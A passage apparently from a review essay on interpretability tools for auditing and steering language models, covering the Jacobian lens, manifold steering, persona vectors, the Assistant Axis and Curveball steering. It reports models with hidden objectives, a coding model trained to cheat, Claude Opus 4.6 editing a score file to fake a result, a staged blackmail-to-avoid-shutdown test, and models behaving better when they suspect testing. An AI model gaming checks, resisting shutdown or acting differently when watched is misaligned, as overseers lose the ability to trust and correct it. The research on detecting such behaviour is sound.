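Wu and Che also audited the ordinary Qwen2.5, with nothing planted in it. A dictionary built from Llama, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo left 73% of Qwen's variance unexplained, compared with 53% when Qwen was also used to build it. Using political text, they found a group of residual features for emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and arguments that put public order above individual rights. Suppressing these features lowered the share of answers framed around law and order from 100% to 42% and had almost no effect on 100 prompts about topics such as recipes and weather. This finding can't be checked against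 a known answer. Wu and Che had decided in advance to look at politics, and they describe the result as a difference from those four models, not as a fact about Qwen's values.

### Reading the words a model might say

Feature dictionaries need labels, and labelling is slow and error-prone. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers at Anthropic try to read an activation directly as a list of words, using a method called the Jacobian lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds the direction in activation space that makes the model more likely to say that word, immediately or later.

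To find these directions, the researchers measure how a small change to the activation *h* at one layer changes the final layer's activations, at the same token and at all later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix *J* for that layer. The score for each word is then, apart from a rescaling step,

*W J h*

where *W* is the matrix the model itself uses to turn its final activations into word scores. The logit lens is the same formula without *J*. Averaging over many prompts matters because it separates a general readiness to say a word from its use in one context.

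The researchers find that at most about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once. They use the name J-space for the set of points that such combinations can reach. The J-space accounts for no more than a tenth of the variance in activations, but it strongly influences what the model reports and its multi-step reasoning. They compare it to the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness, where a small amount of information becomes available to the whole brain. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

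The researchers tested the lens on the model from the 2025 auditing game. They applied it at the start of the model's answers and checked whether "reward" or "bias" appeared among the top 25 words. Both appeared consistently, even for unrelated prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the objective, and the logit lens found neither word in the model that had it. Finding evidence of the objective on unrelated prompts is impressive, but the researchers knew which two words to look for. An auditor who didn't know them might have overlooked them among more ordinary words such as "assistant" and "chat".

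A second test used a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" as the model began to answer, and these words hardly appeared in a clean model. This evidence is somewhat weaker because the model had first trained on synthetic documents about cheating, and the words were already prominent at that stage, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat in practice. The lens may therefore be partly detecting what the model has read about itself. AuditBench's document method was inspired by the auditing game, so both successes may involve the easier kind of target.

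The lens can also reveal whether a model suspects it is being tested, a suspicion that could make an audit misleading. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a staged scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The model never did, but "fake" and "fictional" were active in its J-space while it read the emails. When the researchers suppressed the directions for such words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended partly on recognising the test.

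Turning this into an automatic alarm is harder. The researchers built a score from two words, "fictional" and "simulation", and compared it with another method that translates activations into text. That method had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in audit transcripts as showing an unspoken suspicion. The score separated flagged from unflagged positions with an AUC of 0.853. A score with that AUC could, for example, catch about 80% of the flagged positions while wrongly flagging 25% of the rest, giving about 160 correct alarms and over 23,000 false ones. Auditors would therefore need a second check, which the researchers suggest a language model could provide.

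In the closest thing to a direct comparison of the tools, an automated investigator read six transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6 and judged 18 claims about what the model had represented internally. With the lens, it did modestly better than with SAEs on four claims and worse on one. The lens roughly matched the text-translation method on four of the six transcripts. On a transcript where the model gave an even number after a user asked for an odd one, because a reward function favored even numbers, the lens scored 4.5 out of 10 and the text-translation method scored 10. The text-translation method had an advantage here because its own findings served as the answer key. The investigator was also given the claims to check, so the test skipped the step that AuditBench's investigators found hardest.

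Developers apply white-box tools to material from their own audits. Anthropic describes a scenario from its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in which the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. Anthropic does not say that it used the lens in the audit itself, so the example shows what the tool could have added, not that it influenced a release decision.

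The researchers do not claim that the lens is sufficient for monitoring. It can identify only concepts that are single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. A behaviour that has become automatic may also bypass the J-space. In their example, which resembles the line-breaking study, a model can use a line's length to decide where to break it without that length appearing in the J-space, although the number does appear if the model is told to count. The lens would therefore miss a computation that a geometric description captures well.

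### What geometry has contributed

None of AuditBench's 13 set-ups fits a manifold, measures topology or follows a trajectory. The atlas looks for separate features. The J-space has a shape made of straight pieces. It is a union of cones, one for each group of active words, and each cone contains every combination of that group's directions with positive strengths. This describes activations as sums of features, with words as labels. These experiments therefore give no success rate for a geometric method to compare with the 35.5% for chat alone.

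An objective assigns a value to every situation the model might be in, so it is a function rather than a single value such as Tuesday. The geometric work that comes closest to describing one is *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*. Yocum, Allen and colleagues study representations of functions, which they call feature fields. One of their examples is a value function, which gives the reward an agent can expect from each state of the world. A model's preferences could take this form.

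An ordinary linear probe is a classifier that reads one number from an activation by comparing it with one direction. A linear field probe has a direction φ(*s*) for every situation *s*, and it reads off a whole function:

*f*(*s*) = φ(*s*) · *h*

As *s* varies, φ(*s*) traces a shape in activation space. Yocum and colleagues prove that the geometry of this shape determines which functions the activations can represent linearly. Suppose the situations are times of day and φ places them on a plain circle, at angle θ. Then every function the probe can read has the form *h*₁cos θ + *h*₂sin θ, which rises to one broad peak and falls to a trough twelve hours later. This representation could express "be more cautious at night" but not "insert a vulnerability at 3 p.m. exactly", because a trigger that sharp needs a shape that bends through more dimensions.

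The shape of a representation could help auditors narrow down the objectives it could hold before they find the objective itself. But the shape limits only the functions that a linear probe can read, and a model's later layers can compute others. Auditors would also have to choose the set of situations in advance and get examples with known values to train the probe.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) applies field probes to a language model's beliefs about a bell-shaped distribution of numbers. The researchers trained probes at each layer to identify the distribution's mean from nine possible values between 300 and 700. The probes formed a coherent set whose directions followed the underlying manifold in short straight sections. This is good evidence that a model can represent a whole distribution in an orderly way. But the researchers knew the true mean for every prompt, and nobody has the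 equivalent information about a hidden goal.

Some of AuditBench's behaviours would suit a geometric or dynamic tool. One model becomes much more excitable as a conversation goes on, and another grows increasingly defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects. Following their activations from turn to turn might reveal a drift that one answer wouldn't. The model that favours Russia might sit at an unusual point on a manifold like the one for political bias that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama. These tools should be compared with simpler tests, since an auditor can notice growing excitement by continuing the conversation, and a difference in political position might show up just as clearly along one straight direction.

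The workspace study also has a result that favours discrete descriptions, at least for concepts with names. The researchers gave the model an input that mixed two concepts in varying proportions. In early layers, the activations reflected the mixture. About a third of the way through the model, they began to switch sharply from one concept to the other. By the middle layers, even evenly balanced inputs had mostly settled on one of the two. This resembles the stepwise response to weekdays that Gupta and colleagues found. If a model represented an objective in this way, an auditor would find it either present or absent, like a word, and describing it as a curve would add little.

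Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models and investigator, so other researchers could test a geometric tool on the same 56 targets and add unmodified models to count false alarms. The 14 demonstration-trained models with stronger secrecy training leave the most room for improvement, because no tool beat chat alone on them by more than 2.1 percentage points.

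## Steering along a fitted curve instead of a straight line

An auditor who finds an unwanted behaviour will want to change it without affecting anything else. The usual method is linear steering. Researchers average a model's activations on texts that show a trait, subtract the average for texts that don't, and add some multiple of the difference (the steering vector) to the model's activations while it runs. This takes little compute, but the model's output may become less fluent, unrelated behaviour may change, and on some inputs the trait moves in the wrong direction.

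Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) attribute these faults to steering along a straight line. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, they argue that if a concept lies on a curve, steering should follow the curve.

### Fitting the curve and moving along it

Their running example uses Llama 3.1 8B and the days of the week.

1. They collect activations. They ask 49 questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" (seven starting days, each with one to seven days added) and record the activation at the last token, at layer 28 of 32.
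2. They reduce each activation to at most 64 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most.
3. They average the activations of all questions with the same right answer. Seven questions have the answer Wednesday, so their average serves as the model's point for Wednesday.
4. They fit a cubic spline, a smooth curve that passes through all seven averages and closes on itself.
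5. They pick a start day and an end day, mark 50 points along the route between them, and put each point in place of the model's own activation while it answers a question.
6. They compare the resulting answers with those of the undisturbed model.

The last step needs a second curve. For each question, the team records the probability of each day and lumps all other tokens into one "other" category. It averages these lists by right answer, takes square roots, and fits a spline through the results. Taking square roots makes the straight-line distance between two points proportional to the Hellinger distance

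*d*(*p*, *q*) = ‖√*p* − √*q*‖ / √2

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The undisturbed model puts most of its probability on the right day and much of the remainder on the neighbouring days, so the outputs also form a loop. Wurgaft and colleagues call this loop the behaviour manifold.

Both kinds of steering start at the average activation for one day, *h*₀, and end at the average for another, *h*₁, as *t* goes from 0 to 1.

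Linear steering: π(*t*) = (1 − *t*)*h*₀ + *t* *h*₁

Manifold steering: π(*t*) = *s*((1 − *t*)*u*₀ + *t* *u*₁), where *u*₀ = *s*⁻¹(*h*₀) and *u*₁ = *s*⁻¹(*h*₁)

Here *s* is the fitted curve, which maps a position *u* along it (an angle, for weekdays) to the activation at that position. Linear steering blends the two activations, while manifold steering blends their positions and then uses *s* to find the activation at the blended position.

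Suppose the days lie evenly on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0 degrees and Thursday at about 154. The midpoint of the straight line between them is only cos 77° ≈ 0.22 from the centre. It is 0.81 from the nearest days, Tuesday and Wednesday, and 1.22 from the farthest, Saturday, so it is far from every day and not much closer to Tuesday and Wednesday than to the others. The path along the circle passes through Tuesday a third of the way along and Wednesday two thirds of the way along. It is 38% longer than the straight line, 2.69 against 1.95.

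Wurgaft and colleagues treat the choice between the two as a choice of how to measure length. Linear steering takes the shortest path when every step costs the same. For manifold steering, they multiply the squared length of a step at activation *h* by

1 / (α *e*^(−*E*(*h*)) + β)

where *e*^(−*E*(*h*)) is large where the model's natural activations are common and close to zero where they are rare. If α = 99 and β = 1, a step through an empty region costs ten times as much as the same step where *e*^(−*E*(*h*)) = 1. The longer route around the circle then becomes the cheaper one. In the language experiments, the team follows the spline and doesn't minimise this cost directly.

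### Results on days, months, letters and ages

The team repeated the procedure for months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. On the curved path, probability moved steadily from each value to the next. On the straight path, it often jumped between values that are not neighbours, which the team calls teleportation. Near the middle of the straight path, unrelated tokens together sometimes received more probability than any single value. In the weekday demonstration in Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, the straight path leads to predictions that are not days.

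| Task | Match of distances with the behaviour manifold (curve / straight line) | Departure from natural outputs (curve / straight line) | Reverse test: fit to the activation curve (optimised path / straight line) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

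The first column of results, which involves no steering, gives the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the behaviour manifold. Activation distances measured along the fitted curve were nearly proportional to distances along the behaviour manifold, while straight-line activation distances matched them less well.

A correlation of 0.999 is easier to reach here than it looks. For letters and ages, the researchers supplied the order and drew both curves through the values in that order. Suppose the activations for the letters were scattered at random, all about equally far apart, and the model always put its whole probability on the right letter. Both curves would then have roughly equal steps between letters, so lengths along them would correlate almost perfectly even though the activations had no geometric structure. The weekday and month results are better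 evidence of shape because the researchers inferred the order from the activations. However, only seven of the 91 points in the weekday comparison are averages of real data, and the other 84 are interpolated along the curve.

The second column measures the effect of steering. For an output distribution *p* and the nearest point *q* on the behaviour manifold, the departure is

−log Σ √(*p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ)

If the model naturally put all its probability on one day, an output split evenly between Monday and Thursday would have a departure of about 0.35. Averaged over the four tasks, straight paths departed 2.8 times as far as curved ones.

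For weekdays this may be a ratio of two small numbers. The main text defines the score as an integral along the path, while the appendix describes a sum over the 50 points. If it is a sum, the average departure per point was about 0.019 on the straight path and 0.007 on the curve, which correspond to overlaps of 98% and 99% with natural outputs. For ages the overlaps would be about 76% and 90%, a larger difference. The score also ignores order, so a path that jumped from a clean "Monday" to a clean "Thursday" would score very well. The evidence that the days change in sequence therefore comes from the plots of individual paths.

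The reverse test is more convincing. The team chose 20 output distributions along the behaviour manifold and searched for activations that would produce them. The search started on the straight line, and its objective did not include the activation curve. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the fitted curve with an *R*² of 0.77 (1 would be an exact match), compared with 0.42 for the straight line. The match was much looser for ages. The researchers also confined the search to the 32 dimensions in which natural activations vary most, which kept it away from many unnatural solutions.

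### A grid and a video model

Weekdays have only one coordinate, so Wurgaft and colleagues used an artificial task to test whether steering can change one variable and leave another alone. They assigned ordinary nouns such as "film" and "rain" to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and prompted the model with a 2,048-word random walk between neighbouring squares. A model can learn the layout from the prompt alone and predict which words may come next.

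The team averaged the activations for each square, fitted a smooth two-dimensional sheet through the averages, and moved along one direction of the sheet at a time. The predicted position moved smoothly across the grid while its row stayed the same, or down the grid while its column stayed the same. With linear steering, the predicted position jumped between the endpoints. Results were similar on a 9 × 9 cylinder, in which one direction wraps around. This experiment is the closest to what an audit needs because it checks for an unwanted side effect. But it checks only for movement along the other axis of the same small grid, and the researchers gave the fitting procedure the coordinates of every square.

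They also steered the video model of a car in a valley, described earlier. Straight-line distance is misleading here because the car at the far left wall and the car near the goal have neighbouring activations, so the curve of positions almost closes on itself. Distances along the behaviour manifold had a correlation of only 0.06 with straight-line distances between activations, but 0.99 with distances along the activation curve.

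The figure of 0.99 is weaker evidence for the video model than for language models. The video model outputs images, so the researchers had to define a distribution over car positions, which they calculated from the distances between the activation and the average activation for each position. Because this measure of "behaviour" is computed from the activations, the two curves were likely to match. The independent evidence is that the frames stayed coherent only on the curved path.

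### Moving a belief without changing its spread

*The Shape of Beliefs*, whose team overlaps with that of Wurgaft and colleagues, gives a clearer example of a side effect. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, long lists of whole numbers drawn from the bell-shaped distributions described earlier. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions of the next number had roughly the right mean and standard deviation, or spread. The researchers call this pair the model's belief about the source of the numbers.

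With the spread fixed at 100, the activations for means from 300 to 700 lay along a curve. The researchers then tried to change a belief in a mean of 300 to a mean of 500. For linear steering, they added half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300:

*h* + 0.5 (*h̄*₇₀₀ − *h̄*₃₀₀)

The predicted mean moved as intended, but the spread became much larger than 100, so the model became less certain. Moving the activation along a spline through the average activations for the intermediate means kept the spread close to 100. A second method, which follows the directions of the field probes described earlier, also kept the spread steady, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

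An outside researcher repeated this work and also found that straight steering inflated the spread while the spline preserved it. But probe directions estimated for intermediate means resembled the trained ones much less than *The Shape of Beliefs* reports, even when the researcher ran the original team's released code.

Such curves are also harder to use because the effects of the mean and the spread do not simply add. The team fitted one curve for the mean, with the spread held at 100, and another for the spread, with the mean held at 500. Adding the two displacements did not give the right activation for other combinations. A curve for the mean can therefore be wrong when the model represents a different spread, and researchers would have to fit a surface to both variables together. The work grows quickly, because each further interacting trait multiplies the number of combinations.

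Second, the model leaves the curve even without steering. When the numbers in the prompt switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the spread first widened and took about 300 tokens to settle. The curve of fixed spread leaves out this natural period of greater uncertainty. A wide spread during steering is an unintended side effect, but whether it is unnatural depends on which natural activations the researchers used to fit the curve.

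### How far the comparison reaches

Wurgaft and colleagues designed these experiments to show that geometry matters, and some of their choices made that easier to show. They knew in advance which concept they were steering and could label every prompt with its value. They say that a method for fitting the curve without this knowledge would make their approach much more widely useful. They also note that in their tasks the answer is the concept itself, so its structure appears directly in the outputs. Refusal and flattery would show up in subtler ways, and they leave those traits to future work.

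The layer where steering is applied also matters. The team chose layer 28 to ensure that the model had finished computing the concept. Feucht and colleagues found that in the months task the model finishes the addition well before that layer, so steering there is close to editing the answer. Gupta and colleagues saw a misleadingly smooth response at the same layer. The spline for beliefs was in the last layer of its model. An auditor who wanted to change what a model does with a variable, such as a date that triggers bad code, would have to intervene earlier. Wurgaft and colleagues say they have not tested such intermediate variables.

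The two formulas also give the same result at *t* = 1, where both paths reach the average activation for the end day. Someone who only wants the answer Thursday can get it from either method, so the curve's reported advantage is limited to the points in between. Those points matter if a developer wants an intermediate amount of a trait, such as a slightly more cautious model, or doesn't know how strongly to steer.

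The weekday experiments also leave out the case where a curve might help most. Developers usually add the same steering vector to the activation for every input. If the days are spaced evenly on a unit circle, the vector that takes Monday to Thursday would move Saturday to a point 2.19 from the centre, more than twice as far out as any day. A rotation by three days would take Saturday to Tuesday. Wurgaft and colleagues did not make this comparison, because both of their methods replaced the activation with the chosen point, so its starting value mattered little.

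Manifold steering changes only the part of the activation within the PCA dimensions, while linear steering overwrites the whole activation. This should make almost no difference for weekdays, because the activations for the 49 questions vary in at most 48 dimensions and PCA keeps all of that variation. For ages, which have 909 questions, some of the gap between the methods could come from linear steering also overwriting what lies outside the PCA dimensions.

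The study measured only the next token. It didn't test whether steering degraded the following paragraph or the model's performance on unrelated tasks, and it didn't compare steering with an ordinary prompt. Steering along the curve meets part of the standard for a targeted intervention, because a given position on the curve produced a predictable answer.

### Rival explanations and a published criticism

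Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that the known faults of linear steering come from ignoring the curvature of the representation. They show that straight paths fail for concepts with a known curve. They do not show that steering along a curve fixes the problem for a trait on which linear steering is known to be unreliable, and the faults could have other explanations.

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) measures how sensitive a model is to small changes in the steering vector, using the matrix of second derivatives of a behavioural loss. This loss scores how far the model's behaviour is from the target. Along directions the paper calls sharp, a tiny change in the vector causes a large and erratic change in behaviour. In tests on three model families, with four behaviours and 36 conditions, steering along sharp directions reversed the intended effect in every condition, at rates between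 53% and 100%. The second derivatives describe curvature in the model's response to steering, so a concept could have sharp directions even if its activations lay on a straight line.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) proposes a simpler predictor of how well steering works, based on how cleanly the activations for examples with and without a trait separate. Across model families, simple measures of this separation correlated with how well steering worked, even after the researchers controlled for the main confounding factors. On this account, some steering vectors work poorly because the examples behind them express the trait unclearly, and a curve fitted to the same examples would have the same problem.

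All three explanations could be partly right. For instance, a model's response might be most erratic where natural activations are rare. To compare them, researchers could measure curvature, sharpness and separation on the same traits and check which one best predicts where linear steering fails.

Soon after the paper appeared, *Single Token Geometry 04*, an essay by the developer of a rival theory called Deep Manifold, made a more general criticism. It argues that the word "manifold" is too loosely defined, that the paper gives no mathematical reason why activation and behaviour distances should match, and that the fitted curves are only traces of the computation that produces them. According to the essay, when the developer asked Goodfire on X for a definition, the company replied that "manifolds are surfaces that locally resemble Euclidean space".

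That reply is the standard introductory definition, and it doesn't answer the objection. Many smooth curves pass through the same seven averages, and the spline is one convenient choice. The second objection is also fair, and Wurgaft and colleagues say they did not study where the shared geometry comes from. But a steering method can work without a theory that explains this, and the essay reports no experiment showing that its own theory predicts the effects of steering better. The essay accepts that manifold steering may be useful for diagnosis and limited control.

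### When the desired behaviour is not natural

Both steering studies count an intervention as successful if its outputs resemble those the model produces without it. This is a sensible way to detect garbled text, but a developer may want behaviour that the model doesn't naturally show.

The model that writes insecure code when the year is 2024 is a favourable case because it naturally writes secure code when the year is 2023. A developer could try to move its activations from 2024 back to 2023 along the curve of years. If a model flatters users in every conversation, however, there are no activations from unflattering responses to average. A curve fitted to its behaviour would run from mild to extreme flattery, so steering along it could at best produce mild flattery. To remove the flattery, the developer would have to extend the curve beyond the data, and the score that Wurgaft and colleagues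 use would count the desired behaviour as a departure from the model's natural behaviour.

Natural outputs can also be harmful. If a model lies in some circumstances, an intervention that made it lie more often could stay close to the behaviour manifold throughout. Evaluations therefore have to measure whether the behaviour improved, as well as how close the outputs stayed to the manifold.

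## Steering the traits that safety work targets

The concepts that Wurgaft and colleagues steered all have values in a known order, but the traits that safety work targets have no such agreed order. Researchers can collect answers that show sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and answers that don't, but they have no standard set of steps in between. The same is true of refusal, honesty and corrigibility (a model's willingness to let its developers correct it or shut it down). Two groups of examples can define a straight line but not the shape of a curve, so linear steering is the natural starting point.

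### Character traits as straight directions

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated the usual method for character traits and called the resulting vectors persona vectors. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) follows their procedure for sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). One set of system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) encourages the trait, and another only instructs the model to give helpful answers. The procedure computes one steering vector per layer from the filtered answers to the two sets.

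Barez and colleagues report that changes in a model's character during fine-tuning (further training on a narrower dataset) correlate strongly with movement along the vector for the corresponding trait. Projecting the training data onto that vector before fine-tuning can also flag examples that would induce the trait.

Straight directions can also give graded control. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that personality scores rose steadily as the researchers added larger multiples of a vector. The exceptions were traits such as dependability, which training had already pushed close to the top of the scale. This weakens one argument for curved paths, which is that straight ones skip intermediate values.

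More than one direction can steer the same trait. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reduced sycophancy with ready-made vectors for roles such as a sceptic or a judge. In the open models Gemma and Qwen, the best role vectors achieved 68% and 98% of the reduction in sycophancy score produced by a vector built specifically for sycophancy. The role vectors pointed in quite different directions from the sycophancy vector, although the paper cautions that this doesn't prove they work by different mechanisms. The sceptic and judge vectors caused no errors on 16 factual questions, but the paper did not test general ability.

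The side effects of steering are easy to miss in average scores. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports average coherence scores of 56 to 71 out of 100 for steered answers from the open model OLMo-3-7B, depending on how the researchers built the steering vector. The paper calls these scores relatively high, but the standard deviations were above 20, so many individual answers were much less coherent.

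Chen and Arditi recommended adding the vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards, so that training doesn't have to build the trait into the model's weights. This preventative steering preserved scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, point out that earlier checks had measured only capability. They tested sycophancy and hallucination vectors on three models with three safety benchmarks, and found that preventative steering changed how the models refused requests. The size of the change depended on the trait.

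### Holding a model near its default character

A model's default character as a helpful assistant may also be a direction in its activations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, from lawyers to ghosts. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, giving 1,200 answers. The team averaged the activations for each role and ran PCA on the averages.

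The leading direction was nearly the same in all three models. It ran from fantastical characters to roles such as consultant and reviewer, with the default assistant almost at the consultant end. Between 4 and 19 directions were enough to capture 70% of the variation among roles. The team defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over all fully played roles.

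Lu and colleagues tested the axis with 1,100 prompts that told a model to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request. Without steering, these prompts produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time. Steering towards the assistant significantly reduced that rate and slightly increased refusals in some models. More often, the model engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer.

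Steering the other way made the models more likely to claim to be someone else. Under moderate steering, Qwen, asked to act as a debugger, gave itself a human name and ten years of experience. Under stronger steering, it wrote that it prayed to the god of the code. Stronger steering in this direction therefore changed the kind of behaviour as well as its strength.

Position on the axis also leaves out information that matters for safety. In a two-turn test on Qwen, the distance a role moved the model from the assistant correlated only moderately with how often the model then answered a harmful question (*r* between 0.39 and 0.52). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

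Constant steering changes every activation, including those that need no correction. Lu and colleagues developed a conditional method, activation capping, which changes an activation *h* only when its projection onto the axis *v* falls below a threshold τ:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

If *v* has length 1 and τ is 5, the formula raises a projection of 3 to 5 and leaves a projection of 7 unchanged. The team set τ near the assistant's typical projection and applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

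The best settings cut harmful answers by nearly 60% with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The team chose the layers and threshold from a sweep on these same tests, so the results may be somewhat worse on new ones. After a 60% cut from the original rates, roughly a quarter to a third of the prompts would still produce harmful answers.

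This is the strongest evidence here that a linear direction can change safety-relevant behaviour with few measured side effects. Lu and colleagues say that the assumption of a linear assistant direction is "likely flawed", because a model may represent some of the character nonlinearly or hold it only in its weights. But their method worked without a complete account of the character.

### A steering direction that depends on the starting point

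Capping pushes activations selectively, but always in the same direction. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) also varies the direction. The method needs only examples with and without a trait, not ordered values.

It uses kernel principal component analysis, a version of PCA that works on products of an activation's coordinates as well as the coordinates themselves. For example, products help in an idealised case where a trait is absent in activations near some central point and present in those further out in every direction. The two groups have the same average, so no straight steering vector exists. But their average squared distances from the centre differ, and a step that increases this distance moves each activation outward from where it started.

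Raval and colleagues choose how many coordinates to multiply together through a kernel, a formula for the similarity of two activations:

*k*(*x*, *y*) = (*x* · *y* + γ)^*p*

With *p* = 1 this is ordinary PCA. They use *p* = 2 or 3 and keep 20 dimensions. They average each group of examples in the new space and take the unit vector *u* from one average to the other. For each token, they convert the activation *a* to its position φ(*a*), move it a distance α along *u*, and convert it back:

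*a*′ = φ⁻¹(φ(*a*) + α*u*) + *r*

The last term, *r* = *a* − φ⁻¹(φ(*a*)), restores whatever the 20 dimensions left out. A straight step in the new space usually becomes a curved one in activation space, with a size and direction that depend on *a*. The conversion back to activation space is only approximate.

Raval and colleagues offer two reasons to expect this to help. First, they argue that activation space is curved. They trained small networks to compress activations to a few coordinates and rebuild them. For pairs of points, they then divided the length of the shortest path, measured in the rebuilt activations, by the straight-line distance between the compressed coordinates. The ratio was often well above 1. This is weak evidence of curvature, because the two lengths are in different units. A network that tripled every distance when it rebuilt the activations would give a ratio of 3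 with no curvature.

Their second, more direct reason comes from an experiment on Llama 3.2 1B. They clustered the model's activations for answers that were not corrigible and computed a separate steering vector from each cluster to the matching corrigible answers. These vectors pointed in noticeably different directions from each other and from the overall steering vector, so a single steering vector is a compromise between several.

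The results are mixed. The first four rows of the table give the rise, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing the answer that shows the behaviour. The other rows give the rise in a score out of 100 assigned by a language model judge.

| Trait | Llama 3.2 1B (linear / Curveball) | Phi-3.5-mini (linear / Curveball) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 21 / 17 | 2.1 / 93.4 |
| Power-seeking | 16 / 47 | 2.9 / 14.9 |
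| Wealth-seeking | 15 / 28 | 2.3 / 6.7 |
| Self-awareness | 14 / 24 | 0.6 / 25.4 |
| Humour | 54.9 / 28.2 | 85 / 75 |
| Rudeness | 85.7 / 26.1 | 61 / 100 |
| Excitement | 41.4 / 37.9 | 90 / 90 |
| Sadness | 15.4 / 19.5 | 85 / 100 |

Curveball did better than linear steering in 10 of the 16 comparisons, worse in 5, and tied in one, despite the abstract's claim that it "consistently outperforms" linear steering. Its advantage was clearest on the four multiple-choice behaviours. On Llama, linear steering was far better for humour and rudeness.

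Corrigibility gave the most extreme results. On Llama, linear steering did slightly better than Curveball, even though the team had shown on this same dataset that different vectors work best in different regions. Variation among local vectors is therefore not enough to predict that a curved method will work better. On Phi, Curveball raised the probability of the corrigible choice by 93.4 points, so the unsteered model must have given that choice a probability below 7%. That is odd for a model trained to follow instructions. Phi may have put little probability on either answer letter, in which case some of the gain came from getting it to answer in the expected format.

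The corrigibility questions are about how a model feels about being updated. The experiment doesn't test whether a model that picks the cooperative answer would still resist an update while carrying out a task.

Raval and colleagues suggest a way to decide when to use each method. For each example, they compared the size of Curveball's step with the distance to the paired target. If Curveball adapts well, examples further from their targets should get larger steps. The rank correlation was between 0.38 and 0.54 for power-seeking, wealth-seeking and self-awareness, where Curveball did well. It was −0.42 for corrigibility and near zero for humour and excitement. The pattern fits the Llama results except for sadness, where Curveball did better despite a correlation of 0.09. But they noticed the pattern only after seeing the results, and eight traits are too few to set a reliable cut-off.

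### Curvature in the response to steering

Linear steering can also fail because of sharp directions, along which tiny changes in the steering vector make a model respond erratically. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* measures them in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on four tasks: positive sentiment, correcting a user's misconception (the sycophancy task), respectful replies to provocation, and refusing harmful requests.

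For each task, the team chose a first word that signals the desired behaviour, such as "I" as the start of "I can't help with that". The loss *L*(*v*) is the average negative log-probability of that word when the researchers add the steering vector *v*. Changing the vector by a small amount δ changes the loss to approximately

*L*(*v* + δ) ≈ *L*(*v*) + *g* · δ + ½ δᵀ*H*δ

where *g* is the slope and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives. The team called *H* the steering Hessian. It has a set of directions at right angles to each other, each with a number that measures the curvature of the loss along it. The team called the 15 with the largest curvature sharp and the 15 with the smallest flat. For steps of the same length, the curvature term was 50 to 3,727 times as large along the sharpest direction as along the flattest one it estimated.

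This curvature is in the model's response, whereas a manifold's curvature is in the natural activations. The team shows mathematically that *H* depends mainly on how strongly the later layers amplify each direction. Natural activations could lie on a straight line that crosses a threshold in a later layer, so that a small step flips the answer, or on a circle to which the later layers respond smoothly.

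A control in Qwen supports the distinction. The team compared the 15 sharpest directions for sentiment with the 15 along which ordinary text varies most, and the two sets overlapped about as little as random sets would. Methods that fit a curve within the directions of greatest variation could therefore miss the sharp directions entirely.

The 36 reversal rates of 53% to 100% described earlier, one for each combination of model, task and layer, come from steering with only the sharp part of each standard vector, scaled up to full length. These rates are less striking than they seem, because random directions also went the wrong way on 60% to 86% of inputs in most conditions, and only 17 of the 36 rates were above 86%. The score, as the paper defines it, also compares the probabilities of a desired and an undesired word in the steered model without subtracting the unsteered model's score.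 The clearest reversals were for refusal in Qwen and Llama, at 97% to 100%.

The results on longer answers are better evidence. Sharp directions make up only 1% to 5% of a standard steering vector's squared length, and the team subtracted them. Even when they make up 5%, the cleaned vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.97 to the original, so the two have nearly the same effect on the first word. Over whole answers, the cleaned vector did better in all 25 conditions tested.

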